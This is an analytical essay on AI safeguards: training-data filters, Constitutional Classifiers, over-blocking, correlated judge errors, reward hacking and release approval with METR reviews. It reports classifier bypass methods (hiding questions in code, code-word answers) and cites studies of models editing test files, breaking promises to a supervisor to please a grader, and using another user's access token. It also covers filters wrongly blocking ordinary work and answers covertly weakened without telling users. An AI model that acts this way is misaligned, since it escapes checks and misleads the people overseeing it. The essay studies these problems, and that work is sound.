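Their filter had two stages, a word list and a small classifier. To build the list, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers and then checked its own selections, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection, stayed in without further checks. The classifier examined the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

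| Filter | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, each answer scored separately | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models could not compare the possible answers, filtering reduced their performance to roughly the level of guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept more than half of their advantage over guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering them. Filtering reduced their ordinary knowledge only slightly.

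The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text.

### The documents nobody reads

A filter that removes dangerous knowledge may also remove a lot of harmless material. In a test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Its terms included "coronaviruses" and "antimicrobial surfaces", which also appear in a lot of ordinary medical writing.

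The classifier's threshold matters just as much. The word list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. When O'Brien and colleagues also required a classifier score of at least 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%, because the classifier scored nearly nine in ten of the documents flagged by the word list below 0.5. They usually set the threshold far lower, at 0.0105, because they would rather remove too much than miss something.

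At the scale of a commercial model, even an accurate filter makes more mistakes than people can review. If it wrongly flags 1% of a billion harmless documents, it removes ten million of them. Reviewing those at one minute each would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

Anthropic's researchers checked for false alarms by reading samples of what their filter had flagged, and found that the flags were correct. They do not report reading samples of what the filter kept, where any missed documents would be. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed, but they released their code, so others could rerun the filter.

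Companies have disclosed less about the filters behind their products. By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. The same month, Anthropic published the method and results of its filtering experiment, but not the share of documents removed.

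### Constitutional Classifiers

Filters on live requests face a different problem, because users deliberately look for ways past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's main defense. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful and acceptable content. Language models use the rules to generate examples of both kinds, from which the classifiers learn. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new training data.

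The original system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They set out to reduce both figures.

They also found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful question in fragments through a long piece of computer code, which hid it from the first classifier. They could also have the model answer in code words, which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. The new system reads the request and the answer together, in two stages:

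1. A **linear probe**, a simple formula applied to the model's own activations, monitors every exchange. It costs almost nothing because the model computes the activations anyway.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions they were given.

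The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement, because the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. The 0.05% figure also counts correct and incorrect flags together, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If dangerous requests are rare, most of those flags may be wrong.

### OpenAI's two tiers

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to determine whether content concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology, and a slower one to examine only the content that does. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of an attack from the start. In both designs, a request that looks suspicious goes to another model, not to a person.

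These filters now cover more subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied that rating to all three new models, in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, with safeguards adapted to each model. Outside testers do not always examine the filters. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biology filters so that the testers could measure the model's own capabilities.

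### Who sets the threshold

However good a classifier is, someone has to decide how likely harm must be before it blocks a request. In simplified form, blocking is worthwhile when:

chance of harm × cost of the harm > chance of no harm × cost of a wrongful block

If helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as frustrating an ordinary user, the company should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Most of the requests it blocks may then be harmless, even if the classifier estimates every probability correctly. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a judgment about how bad each outcome is, as well as a measurement of the classifier's errors.

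In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues first set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through.

Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. It added a large "safety margin", meaning that it knowingly blocked requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's published rules for cybersecurity divide requests into four categories:

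| Category | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, though a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated it as a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% figure, because one session may contain many requests and Fable 5's filters covered far more subjects.

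Three days after the launch, the US government also influenced the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and considered the behavior routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

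In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the broad filters by arguing that the realistic alternative was for users to have the weaker Opus model all the time instead of in 5% of sessions, not to have an unrestricted Fable. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 when Anthropic did, but it does not show that the company made the filters the right breadth for each subject.

### What happens after a flag

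The consequences range from giving a weaker answer to warning the government, and Anthropic explains the minor ones in more detail than the serious ones.

| Consequence | Does a person review the case? | What can the user do? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a weaker model | Anthropic describes no review of single cases | Edit and retry, send feedback, or apply for verified access |
| Refusal | Anthropic describes no review of single cases | Edit and retry, or send feedback |
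| Loss of access | Not explained in Anthropic's guidance on flagged requests | Not explained in that guidance |
| Notice to the government | Anthropic promises to investigate first, but does not say who does so | No procedure described |

The first two rows rely on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help article about Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic refuses the request outright when it detects an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so they can flag a user for text that someone else wrote.

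Users can report mistakes through a feedback button, and Anthropic uses the reports to improve the filters. The article does not promise a decision on the individual case, so this is not quite an appeal. A mistaken block can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those flagged for biology. It charges for these to discourage coordinated attacks, and says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

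Professionals can apply for verified access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, separate programs now serve life scientists and security teams. Verification helps because a classifier often cannot tell from a request whether the person has a legitimate purpose. But the life sciences program is for organizations, so it offers little to students or independent researchers.

More serious action is harder to assess. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone developing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. An attacker could also divide a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. Recognizing such a project requires evidence from many requests, which is one reason Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days. It logs every time a person accesses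 that data.

Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The commitment does not specify when the company would report an individual user, or whether the user would have a chance to respond.

### Wrongful blocks

Security researchers ran into Fable 5's filters immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, told followers that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. SC Media also reported that users of the earlier Opus 4.7 had described similar trouble with ordinary programming, structural biology and security teaching materials.

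In its guidance for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warned that the filters could react to text that had little to do with danger, including encoded text and the long strings of characters that identify versions of code. Such strings resemble text that attackers have disguised.

Biology users had the most reason to complain, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the changes the company had made by August. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe permitted harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology queries triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Users could now ask about symptoms and lab results, but the filter still blocked professional work in areas such as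 virology and drug development.

The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people. It does not show how many of the remaining interruptions are mistakes, or whether the new filter misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

In September, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity safety margin again for Fable 5.1. It reports that the filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but triggered more often than Opus 5's.

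Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when a classifier detected work on building advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the policy in the 319-page system card and protested within hours. The company apologized, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the restriction visible. Until then, a researcher whose request was wrongly flagged would have had no reason to report the error and might have relied on the weakened answer.

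### Where people can still take part

The argument for automatic filtering is that people could not do the job by hand. A filter has to act before the next words reach the user. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and flags 0.05% of them. At one minute per flag, reading all 500,000 would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days, and each user would have to wait for a decision.

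People can therefore influence individual outcomes only indirectly, by writing the rules, setting the threshold, hearing appeals and auditing a sample later. Slower checks can also correct a fast filter, though too late for a user who needed the answer at once. Anthropic reports that its classifier for nuclear weapons flagged harmless conversations about current events, and that a later step, which summarized several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

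Users can complain when a filter wrongly blocks their requests, but an attacker who gets past it has no reason to report it. Anthropic therefore invites outside researchers to attack Fable 5's cybersecurity filters and report what they find. Training-data filters get neither such complaints nor such attacks. If a company discovers that it removed useful documents, changing the filter's threshold won't fix a finished model, which would need further training to learn what it missed.

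## Whether the judge and the judged share the same errors

Many of the systems described so far combine several imperfect checks, such as the two stages of Anthropic's request filter and the three judges in its Petri 2.0 audits. A second check helps only if it catches what the first one missed. People who would let models decide can hope that several imperfect checks together make a good one, while people who want to keep the decision themselves fear that all the models will miss the same case. Those who would delegate only to tested judges also need to measure how often the judges miss the same cases.

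### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad items. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The miss rate of each check is p, and r is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, both checks miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases. The second check still catches nearly half of what the first misses, but a team that assumed independence would have expected it to catch 90%.

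The same reasoning applies to an agent and its judge. An agent that takes a harmful action by mistake has already treated the action as acceptable, so a judge that makes the same mistakes will tend to approve it.

### Favoring similar models

A judge may also give a model higher marks because the two are related. This bias is hard to measure, because a model from a strong family may deserve higher marks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a trusted verdict on that answer, rather than with the judge's scores for other models.

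*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates of a judge's bias toward its own model family depend heavily on the method. Four families of older open models judged one another's answers to general prompts. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look biased by 16 percentage points and Yi look unbiased. But this comparison mixes bias with answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers showed that all four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Each word of a family's text was about twice as predictable to judges from that family, and accounting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

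Excluding models related to the judge may not be enough to prevent bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. But a judge can also be biased against its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this in Llama 3 8B, while GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored theirs.

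There is less evidence on safety judgments, but it is more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked whether judges reported fewer failures for models from their own families and found no strong pattern. It treats Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception when that model is the only judge, but Gemini was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

A judge's rating can depend more on where it sees an action than on who took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just acted. Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct in the conversation where they had just taken it. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. In a test with code of known quality, AUROC fell from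 0.99 to 0.89 when the model rated its own code in the same reply. It stayed at 0.99 when the model rated another model's code the same way, so a developer who tested the monitor only on other models' work would have missed the problem.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Anthropic's finding that such labels barely changed Claude's judgments is therefore weak evidence about an agent that reviews its own work as it goes. Starting a new conversation largely avoids this bias, but a model may still not judge related models fairly. Hall and Thompson had only begun to study that question in October 2026.

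### Making the same mistakes

A judge that doesn't favor a model can still make the same errors as that model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate overall. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

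Newer models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

Researchers can express this overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

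n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on judging how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

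Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On general comparisons between answers, these three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, so combining them did not help. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes or debatable choices in the dataset's human labels, which would make the judges look more alike than they are.

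More capable judges tend to make more similar mistakes, but they also make fewer. For judges with error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Applying this to the averages that Hossain and colleagues report for general comparisons gives these rough figures:

| Pair of judges | Error rates | Correlation | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
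| Two small open models | 34% and 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 36% |
| One leading, one small | 8% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |

Two leading models are wrong together far less often than two small ones. The mixed pair does slightly better than the two leading models, even though one of its members is much less accurate. But its members disagree on about a third of the items, which someone then has to settle.

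### Training against a grader

Training can create a second kind of dependence between a grader and the model being trained, even if the two are unrelated. When the grader's score is the reward, the model learns to do whatever the grader scores highly, including things it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in every 1,000, and the grader catches 90. If training eliminates those 90 and leaves the other 10, the model will get a perfect score, and the grader's catch rate will have fallen from 90% to zero. The model may also learn to give more harmful answers that the grader misses, because they earn full marks. A score that was useful at the start of training can therefore be nearly worthless as a release test.

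*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in models that answered medical and scientific questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, checked answers against a list of criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger judges from different companies later checked the same answers. The weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. Early in medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly credited, and by the end this share had risen to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

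Changing the judge does not help if the scoring method is at fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical checklists that added up points for each item. Its score on similar checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the referral should not be buried in text. Requiring related checklist items to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the drop.

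A judge from the same model family as the training grader also detected the decline but made it look smaller. This matters for companies such as Anthropic, which used Claude models both to grade samples of training attempts and to judge the red-teaming sessions for its September release. If those grades influenced what training rewarded, the red-teaming judge is only a partly independent check.

Training against a grader can improve a model. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges that took no part in training confirmed small improvements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests comparing the training grader with a stronger judge from another family every 20 training steps. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, consistent harshness or generosity can't be the reason, because it would shift all of a judge's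 scores by the same amount.

Using a separate grader protects release tests only if the company does not keep adjusting the model until it passes, because repeated adjustment is a slower way of training against the same test.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what its grader wants and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this **reward-seeking**. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards good behavior. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

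1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership or users want another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. The more the copies' behavior differed in the grader's favor, the more the model was following the grader.

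The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
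|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. If an evaluator's test made clear that honesty would score well, the evaluator could have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

The late version also depended more on its beliefs about the grader in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. When the two sides disagreed only about coding style, later versions sided more with the grader on average, but the trend was clear in only two of the four main tests. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Still, the results give evaluators a reason to hide what a test measures as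 well as keep its grader out of training.

### What each remedy removes

Using a judge from another company avoids the bias of a judge toward its own model family, and it can expose tricks that work only on the training grader. But the judge still shares many errors with the other company's models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

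Developers can also use a smaller **trusted model** that they consider too weak to deceive them or secretly cooperate with the model under test. The table of pairs above suggests that its mistakes may also be more independent of the tested model's. On the safety dataset, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%. But a small model misses more problems and raises more false alarms, and it may not understand what a stronger agent is doing.

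Hiding the agent's explanations, as auto mode does, prevents the agent from using them to persuade the judge to approve its actions. It may also make AI analysts less likely to adopt an agent's viewpoint. But the judge can still make the same mistake as the agent when it sees only the actions. The judge also loses evidence, which hurt METR's graders most when they were looking for sandbagging.

A rule-based check, such as a test that runs a program and compares the output, cannot be persuaded and has no related models to favor. But it covers only what its author thought of, and a model can learn to exploit it. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research had trained with software tests as the reward. Both had learned to edit the test files. In one of them, beliefs about the grader shifted coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

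People did not share the models' training, so their errors should be more independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice what the nine models are worth, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. But independence is not enough if the person isn't paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, yet the testers added almost nothing.

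A team can measure how much the errors of two checks overlap by running both on items it knows to be bad. If each check misses 10 of 100 such items, both should miss about one of the same items when their misses are independent, and five or six when the correlation is 0.5. People or some third method should find the bad items, because a set collected with one of the two checks will leave out the cases that check misses.

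## Who signs off on a release, and what they have read

People make different mistakes from a model, so they can catch some that it misses, but only if they see the evidence. The people who approve a release are the last who can catch a mistake before it goes out. Companies usually disclose who these people are, but it is much harder to find out what they read before approving.

### Who writes, who objects and who approves

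Anthropic described its process in some detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and required stronger safeguards for models that crossed them. For the February 2026 release, the company followed four steps:

1. Three internal teams tested several versions of the model for dangerous capabilities and summarized the results in a capabilities report. They counted the highest score that any version achieved.
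2. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticized the report.
3. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.
4. Those two people decided which set of safeguards the model required.

Later that month, Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which relies more on regular risk reports that cover several models at once.

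OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a **safety case**, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

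| | Anthropic (Opus 4.6) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Internal test teams | Internal staff | Internal staff |
| Who challenges it | Alignment Stress Testing | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A corporate governance body |
| What can stop a release | A crossed threshold without the required safeguards | A decision by leadership, or a reversal by the board | Rejection of the safety case |

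At all three companies, the people who write and challenge the assessment are employees. The critics can object, but someone more senior decides. None of the companies' procedures sets a minimum amount of raw evidence that the approver must read.

### From the signature back to the transcripts

Anthropic said it considered Opus 4.6 safe partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. That finding was based partly on a review of how the model had behaved during training. The table traces this part of the evidence backward from the release decision.

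| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Decided which safeguards the release required | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Concluded that training showed no sign of unexpected coherent goals | Anthropic staff |
| Examined examples of concerning behavior | Anthropic staff, in an unstated number of cases |
| Rated every summary for surprising or concerning behavior | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Summarized several hundred thousand transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

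Sonnet 4.5 rated its own summaries rather than the transcripts, so it could not flag a worrying act that a summary had left out. If Sonnet had mentioned the act in 80% of the summaries that should have included one, and flagged 80% of those, 36% of the cases would never have reached a person. But people could not have read all 300,000 transcripts themselves, since at ten minutes each that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

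Anthropic used models similarly elsewhere in the assessment. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checked about 10% of the new model's actions during internal coding work, and Sonnet 4.5 helped analyze what it flagged. In the automated audit, researchers wrote about 770 scenarios, and a version of Opus 4.5 ran and scored about 2,400 investigations based on them.

Staff who used early versions also reported hundreds of observations. In one case, the model needed to log in to a code-hosting site, found an access token that it had identified as another user's, and used it without asking. Staff who read audit transcripts that had scored highly for misuse found that the model could often be tricked into writing hate-speech posts if told they were training data for a hate-speech classifier.

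Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 access to internal messages and most of the evaluation results, then asked for its overall opinion of its successor. The company found the answer "largely fair" but treated it as advisory, because it did not think Claude had the research skills to be an independent authority on the subject.

The public record has two gaps about the final stages of approval. The four-step procedure covers dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic describes no equivalent for approving the alignment assessment. It says only that none of the misbehavior was serious enough to affect its deployment decision. Outsiders also know that the two people who made the final decision received the capabilities report and the critique, but not how much of the underlying evidence they read or whether any objection changed the outcome. Without that information, outsiders cannot apply the four-question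 test for a de facto gate to the final decision.

### How much a staff survey can prove

The decision on whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for automating entry-level research clearly rested on human judgment, because the tests meant to rule this out no longer could. In one test, with an experimental setup, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, while Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The remaining evidence was the survey of 16 employees, in which the number of positive answers fell from five to zero after follow-up.

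Anthropic asked survey participants whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of better tools. It included people in general research and maintenance roles because the model's heaviest users might work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people with little experience of a model may not know what it can do. It had not decided in advance how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold.

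Sixteen people are too few to settle the question. Even if they had been a random sample, zero positive answers would be compatible with about 17% of technical staff believing the model could do the job, and the original five positive answers with anywhere from 11% to 59%.

The follow-up therefore mattered a great deal. Anthropic had a reason for it, since several of the five had contradicted themselves, for example by also answering that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But the company describes contacting only those five. Some of the 11 who answered no may also have misread the question, and following up on just the positive answers can only lower the count.

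Other evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. The company expected a model that had crossed the threshold to receive many positive answers across most kinds of work, so even five might not have been enough to show that it had. Its study of internal use also found that the model failed many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

A wrong answer would also have had a limited effect. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to have a level of security it already had in place and to argue in writing that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic decided to write that argument anyway, as its sabotage risk report. But it published the report on February 10, after the release, so outside readers could not challenge it beforehand.

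The human evidence about biological weapons was stronger because Anthropic measured what people could do with the model instead of asking for their opinions. In one trial, experts with PhD-level training tried to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8. It had lowered this threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts, which made it harder for a result to raise concern, but 6.6 was above both the old and new thresholds.

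Some of the automated biology tests could no longer rule out danger, so Anthropic gave more weight to trials and expert opinion. It still found the result less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had little information about who might try to build biological weapons and what they could already do.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR examined the sabotage risk report more closely than the public could. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the unredacted text and a draft of the internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. Besides agreeing that the overall risk was very low, METR gave separate verdicts on the four main claims behind that conclusion:

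| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | Quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Agreed | Sufficient |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agreed | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Uncertain | Significant problems |
| Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agreed | Significant problems |

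The "uncertain" verdict reflects METR's doubts about the alignment assessment's miss rate.

METR also thought Anthropic's "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the survey result, and that contacting the people who had answered positively might have pressured them to change their minds. It doubted that a small staff survey would reliably detect emerging dangerous abilities, and recommended more rigorous tests, which it believed were still feasible.

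Some of METR's other recommendations concerned judgments that Anthropic had delegated to models. The company had used a model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and staff then did a basic check of those. METR advised using several different models for reviews this important and having people verify their accuracy. It also recommended extending the monitoring of internal coding work from 10% of actions to nearly all.

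METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The two people who approved the release in February did not have that evidence, so METR's agreement in March is weaker support for their decision than it first appears.

The review improved the report. Anthropic revised it after receiving a draft of METR's comments, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR softened or dropped a few others because of information it had received in private, which readers have to take on trust. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and did not use it, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained.

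In May, METR reviewed a related argument in Anthropic's broader February risk report, about the danger of models automating research. This time, METR had also seen the survey questions and details of the follow-up (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion and that the survey was little evidence for it.

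### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and no equity in the company they evaluate.

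According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

| | March 2026 review | October 2026 arrangement |
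|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A report, selected documents and answers to questions | Access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams |
| Veto over publication | Yes | No |
| Redactions | Sensitive information | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data |
| Power to stop a release | None | None announced |

METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This improves on the March terms, because a company that cannot block a critical report has more reason to fix the problem first.

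Even with access, six people cannot read everything. If each read 48 transcripts a day, 300,000 transcripts would take them more than 1,000 working days. They would have to sample, or use models to choose what to read, as METR's staff and their colleague from Redwood did in the Hugging Face investigation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

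Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied.

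Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote, which partly addresses the concern about control. The concern about authority remains, because METR can publish a warning but has no announced power to delay a release. Social ties don't prove bias, and METR's reviews of the survey show that it is willing to criticize Anthropic. But those ties matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when a company most needs an outside opinion.

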